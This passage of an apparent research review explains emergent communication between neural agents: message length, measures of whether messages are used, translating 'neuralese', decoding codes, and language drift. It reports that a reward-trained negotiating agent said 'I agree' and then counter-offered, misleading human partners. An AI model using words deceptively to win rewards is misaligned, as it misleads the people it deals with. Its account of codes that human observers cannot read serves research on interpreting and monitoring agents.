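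The networks' internal representations also differed from human categories. The sender's and receiver's representations of the images correlated strongly with each other (0.98) but only weakly with the input (0.33). For example, the sender's representations of a cabin in a field and a telephone were nearly identical, while its representations of two similar pictures of avocados were very different.

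When agents have only two candidate images, they can get by with crude distinctions. *The emergence of visual semantics through communication games* (2021) describes how agents could summarise low-level visual content in a short code without any concept of the objects shown, and uses Havrylov and Titov's game, with 128 candidates, to look for conditions that discourage this. In the original version of that game, some messages looked much more like descriptions. The message for pizza was 5261 2250 5211, in which the first symbol seemed to mean food, the second baked food and the third pizza. Plausible readings of a few messages do not establish what the whole code refers to, and Keresztury and Bruni (2020), in *Compositional properties of emergent languages in deep learning*, caution that claims of compositional structure often rest on looking over the messages or labelling symbols by hand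 in a narrow setting.

### Why messages run long

People tend to have short words for the things they mention most, a regularity known as Zipf's law of abbreviation. Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2019), in *Anti-efficient encoding in emergent communication*, found the reverse in neural networks. A sender had to identify one of 1,000 items, of which the most frequent came up 1,000 times as often as the rarest. It could use up to 30 symbols from an alphabet of 40. The table gives average message lengths, counting frequent items more heavily:

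| Code | Average length |
|---|---|
| Shortest possible code | 2.29 |
| The 1,000 most frequent English words | 3.68 |
| Learned code with a charge for length | 7.22 |
| Random typing | 21.30 |
| Learned code with no charge | 29.40 |

The most frequent items got the longest messages. When messages were limited to 11 symbols, one sender's message for the most frequent item was 18, 5, 36, 36, 5, 5, 10, 5, 32, 8, followed by an end marker.

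Chaabouni and colleagues traced the preference for long messages to the receiver. Untrained senders showed no such preference, but long messages produced more distinct internal states in untrained receivers, which made the messages easier to tell apart. Extra symbols carried no penalty, so training did not remove them. When the researchers added a penalty for each symbol, frequent items got shorter messages, as in human languages. If the penalty was too high, the agents did not learn to communicate.

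In *Over-communicate no more*, Kalinowska, Davoodi and colleagues (2022) looked for a penalty that would shorten communication without preventing it. In their main task, a speaker that could see a whole maze guided a listener that, in one version, could see only three cells ahead. The shortest route took nine steps and passed two junctions. Without a penalty, the speaker sent a message at every step. With a fixed penalty per message, most pairs failed because speakers sent very few messages early in training, before a code could form. Raising the penalty gradually avoided this, but the agents then sent only slightly fewer messages than they did without one.

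The best results came from making the listener give up a move for each message it requested. Listeners without memory requested 2.06 messages per maze on average, close to the minimum of two, and mostly at the junctions. This probably helps human readers too, because they can connect each message with the turn that follows it. When messages arrive constantly, the same symbol can mean "go up" in a corridor and "go right" at a junction.

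### Limits, newcomers and larger groups

Penalizing agents for sending messages makes their code shorter, but not necessarily more regular. Bailey and colleagues conclude that a compositional code requires fewer symbols than meanings, so that agents have to reuse symbols in combination. But having too few possible messages can keep agents from learning the task. In the larger settings of Chaabouni and colleagues' 2020 experiments, agents needed on average about six times as many possible messages as inputs. With 10,000 inputs and three-symbol messages drawn from 100 symbols, for example, agents must reuse symbols but have a million possible messages.

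New receivers also learn regular codes faster. Chaabouni and colleagues took senders whose codes already worked well for new combinations, stopped their training, and trained new receivers from scratch. The correlation between how compositional a code was and how fast receivers learned it reached 0.87 for receivers of the original design and 0.35 for a simpler design. If experimenters repeatedly replace or reset the receiver during training, a sender with a regular code is set back less each time. Bailey and colleagues count replacing or resetting receivers among the effective methods, but they warn that most of the evidence comes from small networks and simple inputs.

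Larger groups make it harder for agents to keep separate codes. Lazaridou and Baroni describe a game in which one agent had a fruit, the other had two tools, and they had to choose the better tool for the fruit. The agents used different codes depending on which of them had the fruit. In a separate experiment in 2019, Graesser, Cho and Kiela found that adding a third agent was enough to produce a shared code. Lazaridou and Baroni also cite evidence that larger communities develop more systematic languages, but it comes from experiments with people.

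### Success with opposite meanings

*Successful Misunderstandings* shows why a third agent can matter so much. One agent sees a red or green state and sends a signal. The other, in a separate environment, opens or closes a switch. Each colour has one correct action, but the agents do not know which, and the sender never sees what the receiver does. Both agents play both roles. Suppose opening the switch is correct for red and closing it is correct for green. The agents could settle on this arrangement:

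| Sender | State | Signal | Receiver's action |
|---|---|---|---|
| First agent | Red | "ka" | Opens |
| First agent | Green | "bo" | Closes |
| Second agent | Red | "bo" | Opens |
| Second agent | Green | "ka" | Closes |

Two agents can earn the reward in every exchange even if "ka" means red when the first agent sends it and green when the second does. A person who watched how the first agent responds to "ka" would conclude that it means green, and would then misread every "ka" the first agent sends.

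In all 1,000 runs of the experiment, the pairs always coordinated successfully after 10,000 rounds. In about 40% of runs the two agents used the signals in the same way, and in another 40% they used them in opposite ways. When a third agent joined, groups that had started with a shared code recovered, but those with opposite codes did not. After another 10,000 rounds, the average reward across all runs was still only 0.80, where 1 is perfect.

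Groups that started with three agents, all playing with one another, almost always reached a shared code and could later absorb a fourth agent. A third partner favours a common code here for the same reason as in Piriyajitakonkij and colleagues' foraging game. If two of the three never interact, however, both can use one code to address the third agent and another to understand it, and opposite codes appeared again in that condition.

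### Whether to call the codes languages

Peters and colleagues apply the term "emergent language" to any such code, based on how it arises. Bailey and colleagues also call the codes languages, because their meaning comes from the agents' environment and their structure and use can change over time. They add that these languages are profoundly non-human and may contain nothing like words or sentences. Lazaridou and Baroni even describe the code in the photograph game as "too human" because it makes no more distinctions than the task requires, though this economy evidently does not extend to message length.

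Sceptics focus on how the codes are structured. Kottur and colleagues found that most of the codes their agents invented were effective but neither compositional nor interpretable, and concluded that natural language does not emerge "naturally". Keresztury and Bruni stress that human languages can describe a potentially infinite range of things with a finite vocabulary, whereas an emergent code serves only to complete its task. Human languages also build meaningful words out of meaningless sounds, and Bailey and colleagues report that Ueda and colleagues (2023) did not find this layering by default in emergent codes.

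The sexton's two lanterns would count as a language under the broad definition if the sexton and the colonists were artificial agents, so that definition gives little idea of what a code can express. The structural criteria are more useful for predicting whether a person could learn to read a code, but codes meet them to different degrees. Chaabouni and colleagues note that human languages are not perfectly compositional either, since many words are ambiguous until the rest of the phrase settles their meaning. Researchers disagree less about the facts than about the word "language". Peters and colleagues accept that encouraging agents to communicate will not automatically give their code the characteristics of natural language, and Kottur and colleagues themselves call the codes "invented languages". Calling a code a language can mislead people into looking for a vocabulary, which the agents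 that succeeded on random noise do not appear to have had.

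## Testing whether a message is used and what it means

Researchers don't need to be able to read a code to find out whether agents use it. The simplest evidence is that agents with a channel get more reward than agents without one, but this does not show which messages mattered or to whom. *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (Lowe, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) therefore separates what the sender does from what the receiver does. It reports that most measures then in use covered only the sender.

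In their formal definition of positive signalling, an agent's messages m depend statistically on its observations o or its actions a over an episode:

p(m, o) ≠ p(m) p(o) or p(m, a) ≠ p(m) p(a)

An agent shows positive listening if at least one message m from another agent changes its behaviour:

‖π(o, m) − π(o, 0)‖ > 0

Here π(o, m) is the listener's policy when it observes o and receives m, and 0 is a blank message. The double bars denote the distance between the sequences of events that the two responses would lead to.

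Lowe and colleagues acknowledge that most agents with a channel meet these conditions to some degree. Cope and Schoots (2021), in *Learning to Communicate with Strangers via Channel Randomisation Methods*, tightened both. In their version, a message signals an observation only if it depends on that observation when everything else the sender has seen and done stays the same. They also count how many alternative messages would have changed the listener's response. A listener that responds only to whether a message has arrived, and not to its content, passes the original test but scores only 1 on this count.

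### One bit sent, none used

Most measures of signalling and listening are forms of mutual information, which is the amount that knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Speaker consistency is the mutual information between an agent's message and its own next action:

SC = Σₐ Σₘ p(a, m) log [p(a, m) / (p(a) p(m))]

Replacing the action with the state gives the information a message carries about what the sender saw. Suppose the sexton always hangs one lantern for land and two for sea, and the two routes are equally likely. "Land, one" and "sea, two" each have a probability of 0.5, and the other pairings never occur. Each of these two pairings contributes 0.5 × log₂ [0.5 / (0.5 × 0.5)] = 0.5, so the signal carries one bit about the route, the most possible with two states.

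Now suppose the colonists always guard the road. "Road, one" and "road, two" each have probability 0.5, but "road" has probability 1. Each pairing contributes 0.5 × log₂ [0.5 / (1 × 0.5)] = 0, so the signal carries no information about what the colonists do.

*Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues, 2018) uses the term "instantaneous coordination" for the mutual information between one agent's message and another's next action. This score can be high when the message has no effect, and zero when the message is used. Suppose lanterns in a church signal to colonists whether the British are coming by land (one lantern) or by sea (two), and each happens on half of the nights. If the colonists can see the ships for themselves and never look at the church, their action still matches the signal every night, and the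 score is one bit. Now suppose they do rely on the lanterns, but want to stop the British on half of the nights and slip past them with supplies on the other half. One lantern then sends them to the road as often as to the shore, as do two, so the score is 0.

Lowe and colleagues point out that the measure misses listeners like the smugglers, whose response to a message depends on the situation. They still count a positive score as sufficient evidence of listening. That inference is unreliable when both agents can see the same thing, as they could in Lowe and colleagues' experiments.

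Their alternative, the causal influence of communication (CIC), requires an intervention. The tester takes one situation, changes only the message, and records how the listener's action probabilities change:

CIC = average over situations of Σₘ Σₐ p(m) p(a | o, m) log [p(a | o, m) / p(a | o)]

Here p(a | o) is the listener's average behaviour in that situation across the possible messages. The table compares the measures, in bits, for a sexton who always signals correctly:

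| What the colonists do | Signal and route | Signal and action, from observation | Signal and action, from intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always guard the road | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Watch the ships and ignore the lanterns | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Stop the British on half of the nights, avoid them on the rest | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Always guard the route the lanterns indicate | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The last column weights both signals equally. Lowe and colleagues instead weight each message by how likely the sender was to send it in that situation. If the sexton never erred, one signal would get all the weight in each situation, and the formula would give 0 even if the colonists followed the lanterns every night.

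### Messages that tracked actions and changed nothing

Lowe and colleagues tested these measures on matrix games, in which two agents act simultaneously and a table lists each agent's reward for every combination of actions. The agents' interests partly conflicted, and both could see the table. Before acting, one agent sent a message, which did not reduce its reward, and the other replied.

When the payoffs stayed the same in every round, the agents learned no signals, since they could adapt to each other's habits directly. The researchers then drew new payoffs at random for each round, which made the partner's next action harder to predict, and the messages began to track the senders' actions. One agent's messages clearly indicated which action it was about to take. An observer who looked only at the sender would have thought the protocol was successful.

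The partners were almost entirely ignoring it. With two actions per agent, changing the message had next to no effect on the partner's action probabilities in 89% of games. With four actions the figure was 98%, and with eight it was 99.9%. Lowe and colleagues also trained agents whose partners received a random message in place of the real one, so that nothing an agent sent could ever matter. Speaker consistency hardly changed. The table gives it in natural logarithms, in which one bit is 0.69:

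| Actions per agent | Normal training | Partner receives random messages | Message output left untrained | Separate network for messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| 4 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.43 | 0.12 |
| 8 | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.02 |

The last two columns indicate the cause. Each agent normally had one network with two outputs, one for actions and one for messages. To choose good actions, the shared part of the network had to sort situations by which action was best. Anything computed from that sorting tends to vary with the action, so even an untrained message output with random weights produced "informative" messages. When messages came from a separate network, the effect largely disappeared.

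The partners did not learn to use the information in an agent's messages, but they had little to gain from it because the payoffs already provided much the same information. Lowe and colleagues trained additional networks to predict an agent's action, and these did about as well without its message as with it.

The same pattern appeared when agents played repeatedly and remembered the previous five rounds. Lowe and colleagues suspect it could arise wherever actions and messages share network layers, a common design in reinforcement learning, but they don't claim it happens often.

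### Closing the channel

A closed-channel test compares the rewards of agents that can communicate with the rewards of agents that cannot:

Δr = average reward with the channel − average reward without it

Agents with a working channel earned 1.43, 1.63 and 1.12 in the three sizes of matrix game, and agents with scrambled messages earned 1.42, 1.60 and 1.13. The working channel therefore gave no measurable benefit.

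Lowe and colleagues recommend training both groups from scratch. Muting the channel after training is easier, but neural networks often fail on unfamiliar input, so blank messages may disrupt an agent that never learned anything from the real ones. A large drop in reward after muting is therefore ambiguous. A negligible drop is better evidence that the agents weren't using the messages, because unfamiliar input would, if anything, have made performance worse. Hill and colleagues' grid agents, for example, did almost as well when every message was replaced with a constant.

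A positive Δr shows that the agents use the channel somehow. A Δr of 0 does not prove that they ignore it, because agents without a channel may reach the same reward by settling on a fixed convention. If all the network's weights on incoming messages are 0, messages cannot affect behaviour. Nonzero weights prove little, however. In the matrix games, the weights on messages were about as large as those on the payoffs.

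### Paying agents to be influential

If influence can be measured, it can also serve as a reward. Jaques and colleagues did this in two games where a group of agents gathers a limited supply of apples, and where each agent can gain in the short term by acting against the group's interest. An agent k received

r = αe + βc

where e is the ordinary reward from the game, c is a reward for influence, and α and β set their relative importance. For messages, the influence reward was

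c = Σⱼ D[p(aⱼ | mₖ, sⱼ) ‖ p(aⱼ | sⱼ)]

The sum runs over the other agents j. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one set of probabilities differs from another and is 0 when they are identical. It compares the probabilities of agent j's actions after k's actual message with their average across the messages k might have sent, both given j's own view of the game, sⱼ. Averaged over many messages, this is a form of the mutual information that CIC measures.

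In a first experiment, the agents had no message channel, and the reward was for influencing others through actions. One agent learned to move only when it was pursuing an apple. Its neighbours could not always see the apples, but they could tell whether there were any by whether it moved, so its movement became a binary signal.

In a further experiment, each agent also sent one symbol per step over a separate channel. The reward for influence applied only to the choice of symbols, and agents still learned their other actions from the game's reward alone. For most of training, these groups earned more than groups whose messages were trained on the game's reward. In one of the games, the best setting for α was 0, so the agents learned what to send purely from its effect on others.

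Even in these groups, influence exceeded its average in fewer than 10% of steps, and messages were closely related to the listeners' next actions only in those steps. A measure averaged over a whole episode could easily miss this relationship.

Jaques and colleagues argue that influence through messages has to help the listener. A listener trained only on its own reward can ignore messages, so it should respond only when doing so increases that reward. They found that agents that were influenced more also received more reward, with correlations of 0.67 and 0.34 in the two games across 100 training conditions. The correlations fit the argument but do not prove it, since a favourable training condition could increase both influence and reward. In Eccles and colleagues' digit task, rewarding influence led to no successful runs, which suggests that the method does not work everywhere. Jaques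 and colleagues also note that their agents met repeatedly, so an unreliable sender would have lost its influence, and that this protection may be absent when agents meet only once.

### Translating messages by the beliefs they produce

Once researchers know that a message matters, they can ask what it means. Andreas, Dragan and Klein (2017), in *Translating Neuralese*, proposed translating agents' messages into English. They used "neuralese" for the lists of numbers that agents exchange when a continuous channel joins their networks, as in DIAL. The word has since become a general term for such machine codes.

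Translation software usually learns from texts that exist in both languages, but no such texts exist for neuralese. Agents and people can play the same game, however, and Andreas and colleagues count two messages as equivalent if they would lead a listener to the same beliefs about the speaker's situation. For a message z, the belief that the speaker is in situation x is

β(x | z) = p(z | x) p(x) / Σₓ′ p(z | x′) p(x′)

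which is Bayes' rule applied to how often the speaker sends z in each situation. (The full version also takes account of what the listener can see.) The best translation of z is the phrase z′ with the smallest divergence D[β(z) ‖ β(z′)].

Suppose a slightly careless sexton hangs one lantern on 90% of the nights when the British come by land and on 10% of the nights when they come by sea. A listener who sees one lantern should put the probability of land at 0.9. Suppose also that human watchmen in the same position shout one of three phrases:

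| Phrase | Use when by land | Use when by sea | Resulting belief in land | Divergence from "one lantern" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "They're coming!" | 80% | 80% | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| "By land!" | 19% | 1% | 0.95 | 0.02 |
| "By sea!" | 1% | 19% | 0.05 | 2.38 |

A method that picks the phrase people most often use in the same situations would translate one lantern as "They're coming!" A method that picks the phrase that gives a listener the same beliefs would translate it as "By land!", although people seldom say that.

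Andreas and colleagues considered matching the listener's actions instead, but decided against it because a false translation can produce the right action. In their example, a listener must pull a lever marked "large" or "small" to match the size of a shape, which may be a large triangle, a large hexagon or a small octagon. The listener's language has only two words, "few" and "many", for the number of sides. "Many" is the accurate translation of "hexagon", but it leaves the listener unsure which lever to pull because it also describes the octagon. "Few" makes the listener think of the triangle and pull the correct lever, but it would mislead anyone trying to understand the speaker.

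Preserving beliefs also limits how much reward the listener can lose by acting on the translation. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the listener chooses the best action given its beliefs, and the divergence is at most D, then the expected loss is at most √(2D). This bound is loose, since a divergence of 0.02 allows a loss of 0.2, and a divergence of 0.5 or more allows any loss up to the maximum of 1.

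The method did well in games where a speaker identified one of two colours or birds, and less well in a driving game where two cars that could not see each other had to avoid colliding. To score the translations, the researchers gave each one to a simulated human listener that had to decide which of two situations the speaker was in. The listener was right 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Two agents sharing the original code scored 85%, and human messages scored 77% with the same simulated listener. When agents played alongside recorded human drivers, 67% of journeys were completed with translation by beliefs and 64% with randomly chosen translations, so journey completion was not a sensitive test of what the messages meant.

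The approach also has limits that better data would not remove. It can only choose among phrases that people used in the game, so a message that expresses a distinction nobody made will get the nearest available phrase. It treats each message as a unit and does not look for meaningful parts. The formula uses the belief that an ideal listener would form from the sender's habits, so one lantern still translates as "By land!" even if the colonists always guard the road and learn nothing from it.

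Levy, Paradise and colleagues (2025) used no human players in *Unsupervised Translation of Emergent Communication*. They trained agents to pick out photographs using six-symbol messages, then gave a translation system those messages and a separate collection of English captions, without showing it which caption went with which message. The translations scored between 6.1 and 9.2 on a standard 0-to-100 measure of overlap with human captions, depending on how similar the photographs in the game were. Messages from untrained agents scored 0.07. The same system scored 5.65 on Chinese captions, so even a real language scores low under these conditions.

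The translations usually identified the main object but could add things that were not there, such as a mouse. A system trained on captions will produce a plausible caption, so fluent output is poor evidence that the details came from the message. Levy and colleagues suggest checking this by translating the English back into the code and testing whether the receiver can still use it.

### Finding rules and word-like units

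Other methods look for the parts of a message that carry meaning. One approach, from the linguist Zellig Harris, uses only the messages. In English text, the next letter usually gets easier to guess as a word goes on, and harder to guess where a new word begins. Software can therefore split a message wherever the next symbol becomes harder to guess.

The pieces do not necessarily mean anything. *Lewis's Signaling Game as beta-VAE For Natural Word Lengths and Segments* (2023) notes that the same procedure will also cut up random strings, and that emergent codes have no correct segmentation to compare with. In *Discovering Properties of Inflectional Morphology in Neural Emergent Communication*, Gilberti, Storks and Dai (2025) tried to check whether pieces were meaningful by testing whether they tracked single attributes better than individual symbols did. The check was informative on artificial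 languages with a known structure, but it also gave high scores to random languages.

Methods that compare messages with what the sender saw can do better. *Morpheme Induction for Emergent Language* (Boldt and Mortensen, 2025) introduced an algorithm called CSAR, for "count, select, ablate, repeat". It counts how often each string of symbols occurs with each combination of attributes, selects the pair with the highest mutual information, and deletes that pair from the data. It then repeats these steps on what remains.

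The example of the 16 coloured shapes shows why this tends to find small units. If A to D stand for the colours and E to H for the shapes, "A" occurs in a quarter of messages, always with red, and the pair scores 0.81 bits. "AE" occurs in one message in 16, always with a red circle, and that pair scores 0.34 bits. The algorithm therefore picks out "A" as red before it reaches "AE" as a name for the whole object.

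In English data, CSAR found units such as "-ed" for the past tense, and "bike" and "bicycle" for the same object. In one emergent code, it paired 32 with "circle", 7 7 with "not blue", and 6 12 6 12 with "green or yellow". For objects with four attributes of four values each, an emergent code's dictionary could have had 16 entries, but CSAR found 223, averaging about three symbols each. The codes had more synonyms than ambiguous forms, which Boldt and Mortensen explain by the reward: ambiguity causes mistakes, while having several names for one thing is not penalized. They also caution that nobody knows the true units of an emergent code, so the evidence that CSAR works comes from human and artificial languages.

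*Automated Semantic Rules Detection (ASRD) for Emergent Communication Interpretation* (Vanderplaetse, Siebert and Dupont, 2026) presents a method for finding rules tied to positions in the message. ASRD groups messages by an attribute, such as the first shape in the picture, and finds positions where every message in a group has the same symbol. If several positions vary together, it records them as a combination. Finally, it discards positions that never change in any group, because they cannot distinguish anything.

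Vanderplaetse and colleagues first applied ASRD to simple pictures of two shapes, one placed to the right of the other, above it, or diagonally from it. In one version of the experiment, the messages had ten symbols. Seven never changed, and the other three carried information about the shapes. For instance, the symbol 10 in all three positions meant that both shapes were filled in and that one was a circle and the other a square, without indicating which was which. ASRD found no rule for where the shapes were placed, which would help to explain why listeners picked the right picture only 24% of the time.

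The agents did much better with photographs of people, animals and round objects, scoring about 95%, but ASRD's rules were less useful. For one sender, each rule took up all the variable positions and stood for a single value, such as "skateboarding", so knowing one rule didn't help in working out another. ASRD can also only link symbols to attributes that researchers supply, so it would miss a symbol that tracks a picture's brightness if brightness were not on the list.

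### Speaking the code to the receiver

The best way to check a dictionary of agents' messages is to use it. Lipinski, Sobey and colleagues (2024) did this in *Speaking Your Language*, with agents that had to describe positions in a list. The receiver saw a long list of numbers, and the sender saw five neighbouring numbers with one hidden. The sender had to identify the hidden number in three symbols, so a sensible message would be "two to the right of 18". All 16 pairs of agents succeeded more than 98% of the time.

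To build a dictionary, the researchers measured how much more often each message, or part of one, occurred with a given number or position than it would by chance. In one pair, 11 11 11 meant that the hidden number was at the start of the list. Another message was 7 0 2, in which 7 meant "two to the right of" and 0 2 meant 18. The researchers then composed messages from the dictionary and sent them to the receiver, which would be right 20% of the time by guessing:

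| Messages composed from the dictionary | Average success | Best pair |
|---|---|---|
| Position at either end of the list | 90% | 94% |
| Whole message for a number and its position | 36% | 37% |
| Part for the number only | 22% | 28% |
| Part for the number and part for the position | 30% | 78% |

The dictionary's entries for the ends of the list were clearly right. The composed messages worked well for at least one pair, and adding the part for position improved the average, so it had some of the effect the dictionary predicted. But an average of 30% is far below the 98% that the agents achieved by themselves. Lipinski and colleagues suggest that some symbols may depend on context, much as English speakers "pilot" a plane but not a car. Without the test on the receiver, the dictionary would have looked equally convincing for every kind of message.

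### What a successful decoding shows

A dictionary built from a sender's messages and observations shows that the two are correlated. This correlation can be enough to predict what the sender has seen, which may be all that someone monitoring the agents needs. CSAR's units, ASRD's rules, and translations that nobody has tried on the receiver are all evidence of this kind.

If changing a message changes the receiver's response, the message is a cause of the receiver's behaviour, but the sender and receiver may still disagree about what it means. The lanterns influence colonists who read them backwards just as much as colonists who read them correctly.

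A message has a shared meaning only if the receiver responds in a way that suits the situation the sender's message indicates. Lipinski and colleagues' test checks this by counting only the receiver's correct choices. Agents that take turns as sender and receiver need the test in both directions, because they may use the same signals with opposite meanings, as some pairs did in *Successful Misunderstandings*.

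Even then, one lantern could be a report or an order. An experimenter can tell which by changing what the receiver wants. If colonists are smuggling supplies past the British and take one lantern as a report that the British are coming by road, they should avoid the road. If they go to the road anyway, they are treating the lantern as an order.

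## How agents that start from English drift away from it

Engineers often train an agent to imitate human text, then reward it for completing a task such as translating a sentence or settling a negotiation. The agent starts with ordinary words and grammar but can lose them as it gets better at the task. Researchers call this language drift.

### What the reward leaves unprotected

*Supervised Seeded Iterated Learning for Interactive Language Learning* (2020) describes the two stages of training. In the first, called pretraining, the agent learns to predict each word wᵢ of a human text from the words before it and the context c. Training minimises

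L = −Σᵢ log p(wᵢ | w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁, c)

In the first stage, the loss rises when the agent's predictions move away from what people write. In the second stage, the agents maximise a task score that usually has no term for wording, so two messages that lead the partner to the same action earn the same reward.

Suppose that the sexton can shout in English and the colonists start out understanding him. The table gives the average reward for three ways of shouting:

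| What the sexton shouts | Colonists who never change | Colonists who keep learning |
|---|---|---|
| "They are coming by land" or "They are coming by sea" | 1 | 1 |
| "Land land land" or "Sea sea sea" | 1 | 1 |
| "Sea" for a land attack and "Land" for a sea attack | 0 | 1, once they have adapted |

If the colonists never change, swapping "land" and "sea" would send them to the wrong place, so the reward preserves the meanings of those words. It does not preserve grammar if the colonists respond to broken English as they do to correct English. If the colonists also keep learning, the reward does not preserve the meanings either.

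Drift can happen without lowering reward, but that doesn't explain why it happens. *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning* (Lu, Singhal and colleagues, 2020) compares it to catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network loses an old skill while learning a new one. Some odd wordings may also earn slightly more reward than ordinary English. In *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding* (Lee, Cho and Kiela, 2019), an agent trained on reward alone used the most common English words far less than people do. The paper suggests that these words did little to help the partner tell one message from another.

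### Changes in form, meaning and use

Lu and colleagues distinguish three kinds of drift, drawing on earlier work by Lazaridou and others:

| Drift in | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Form | Grammar | "Is it a cat?" becomes "is cat?" |
| Meaning | What a word stands for | "An old teaching" means "an old man" |
| Use | How words relate to actions | An agent agrees to a deal and then makes a different trade |

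Lee and colleagues used a translation game to measure the changes in form and meaning. One agent translated French picture captions into English, and a second translated that English into German. The first agent's reward depended on the probability the second agent assigned to the correct German caption. Both agents kept learning during the game. The researchers had human captions in all three languages, so they could check both the English and the German. They did not use the English captions in this training.

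The German's score on BLEU, which measures overlap with human text from 0 to 100, rose from 16.30 to 24.51, while the English's score fell from 27.18 to 12.38. For a picture of an old man in a black jacket looking at a table, the English began "a old teaching black watching on the table table table". The second agent still produced a German sentence about an older man looking at the table, but changed his black jacket to a black shirt.

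In one run, the first agent wrote "punk" for "child" in 15 of the 35 cases where the human caption had "child", although nothing in the training data linked the two words. In the examples that Lee and colleagues print, the second agent correctly translated "punk" as "Kind", the German word for "child". The two networks had evidently settled on a new, arbitrary convention that would have misled a reader who knew English.

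Drift in use can be harder to spot than drift in form, because every sentence may still be good English. Facebook's 2017 negotiation project produced examples of both, though its example of drift in form is much more famous.

### Facebook's negotiating agents

Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017), in *Deal or No Deal*, trained agents to divide books, hats and balls by exchanging messages in English. The agents first imitated 5,808 negotiations between people, then practised negotiating for points. When the researchers updated both agents during practice, the messages diverged from human language. They therefore stopped updating one agent after the imitation stage, and followed every four reward updates with one update on the human dialogues.

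With these safeguards in place, the agent's perplexity on unseen human messages rose from 5.47 to 5.86. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts a text. This rise means that the typical probability the agent gave to the word a person actually used fell from about 18% to 17%.

That change is small and may not be a loss of English, since Lewis and colleagues point out that an agent with a different strategy would also find human messages less predictable. The reward-trained agent did marginally better than before on a second measure, how highly the model ranked the message a person actually sent among 2,083 candidates. The paper gives no figure for the pair of agents that both kept learning, so the rise to 5.86 does not measure how far they drifted.

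The safeguards did not fully prevent the agent from misusing words. Its strongest version sometimes opened a message with "I agree" or "Deal" and then made a counter-offer, which frustrated human partners. Lewis and colleagues suggest that this came from the human data, where messages beginning with "I agree" often come at the end of a negotiation and are rarely followed by more bargaining. An agent that learns from partners modelled on those data can therefore learn that "I agree" helps get its offers accepted. Because the partner was frozen, it kept reacting to the phrase in the same way, which rewarded the misuse.

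### The story that Facebook shut its agents down

Facebook announced the research in a blog post on 14 June 2017. The post explained that the researchers had frozen one agent because, when both learned, they "developed their own language for negotiating". Six days later The Atlantic published a transcript, which Nextgov's *What an AI's Non-Human Language Actually Looks Like* (2017) reprints. In it, an agent called Alice keeps sending messages such as "balls have zero to me to me to me", with "to me" repeated up to eight times. The other agent, Bob, replies with lines such as "i can i i everything else", followed by a row of full stops.

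The story changed as other outlets retold it. In mid-July Fast Company's design site wrote that the researchers had noticed the new language. "Then they stopped it", it added, a line that Slashdot's *Facebook's AI Keeps Inventing Languages That Humans Can't Understand* repeated. Snopes notes that the next day Elon Musk warned US state governors about the dangers of AI. By the end of the month, headlines described a shutdown. IBTimes UK's *Facebook shuts down AI experiment after chatbots start speaking* quoted the robotics professor Kevin Warwick, who called the event a milestone and said that anyone who thought it was not dangerous had "their head in the sand". According to The Register's *Facebook pulls plug on language-inventing chatbots* (2017), the Sun asked whether machines were taking over and the Australian channel Seven News spoke of an "artificial intelligence emergency".

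Rebuttals to the headlines appeared almost at once. *No, Facebook Did Not Panic and Shut Down an AI Program* (McKay, 2017) was published on 31 July, and the same day Dhruv Batra, one of the researchers, called the coverage "clickbaity and irresponsible" (Business Standard, 2017).

The story was partly true, since the agents did stop using English as people do and the researchers did end those runs. Batra explained, "There was no reward to sticking to English language". Mike Lewis, who led the paper, told Snopes that the team wanted bots that could talk to people, so it stopped the experiments in which the bots could not and used other techniques.

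The claims of panic and a cancelled project were false. Newslaundry's *How the story of Facebook “shutting” its AI* (2017) traced how some outlets turned a change to the program into a shutdown. Facebook had published its remedy more than six weeks before the worst headlines, so it cannot have been responding to an emergency in late July. The project had also produced agents that negotiated with people in English. Netimperative adds that Facebook never used the agents in a product, and quotes Batra pointing out that research on agents inventing languages goes back decades. Warwick's wider worry, about machines that can act physically and whose messages nobody understands, does not depend on the false claims, but these agents could only divide imaginary books, hats and balls.

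The published transcript doesn't show what "to me to me" meant, or whether it meant anything. Batra gave an imagined example of how such codes can work, in which an agent says "the" five times to ask for five copies of an item. Snopes went further and called the agents' wording "easily decipherable", but the transcript gives neither the values of the items nor the final deal. Alice wrote "to me" eight times in each of four messages and seven times in each of her other two. The games in the paper never had more than seven items in total, so if this game followed the same rules, the eight repetitions cannot be a simple count of the items she wanted.

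The repetition may have had a more mundane cause, such as a reward that didn't encourage the agents to end a message. Lee and colleagues' translation agent tended to repeat itself for that reason. In the Language Log post *balls have zero to me to me to me to me* (2017), the linguist Mark Liberman compared the transcript to Google Translate's output for nonsense input. He answered "Probably not" to the question of whether the agents had something like a new human language, though he thought there was too little information to tell.

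A Facebook spokesperson told The Atlantic that conversations like this one sometimes still ended in a deal. Those deals are weak evidence that the words carried information, because both agents could see the items on offer and might have learned a default way of dividing them. A better test would be to vary the number of repetitions and see whether Bob's choices changed.

### Mixing in human data

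The simplest remedy, and one of the two that Facebook used, is to keep training the agent on human text while rewarding it for the task. The total loss becomes

L = L_task + α L_human

where α sets the weight of the human text. Lu and colleagues tested this in the French–English–German game. With reward alone, the German score rose by 11.3 points and the English score fell by 10.2. An α of 0.1 raised the German score by 11.8 but did not stop the English from drifting. Values of 1 and 5 did stop it, with gains in German of about 11.7 and 9.0.

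The downside was therefore negligible at the middle setting and substantial at the highest. The right setting may change with the task, and finding it takes experiments. Lu and colleagues also warn that the method depends on the quality of the human data, which may be scarce, noisy or only loosely related to the task.

Freezing the agent that writes English prevents its messages from drifting, but its partner then has to do all the adapting. In the same game, freezing that agent raised the German score by only 5.3 points.

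### A penalty for leaving the original model

Instead of supplying more human text, designers can compare the agent with a copy of itself from before the reward training. The agent then maximises

average reward − β D[π ‖ π₀]

Here π gives the agent's current message probabilities, π₀ gives the original model's, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them. The weight β sets the strength of the penalty. If the partner does not change, the best policy gives each message m a probability proportional to

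π₀(m) exp(r(m) / β)

where r(m) is the average reward for sending it. If two messages earn the same reward, their relative probabilities stay as they were in the original model. The penalty therefore settles, in favour of ordinary English, the ties that reward alone leaves open.

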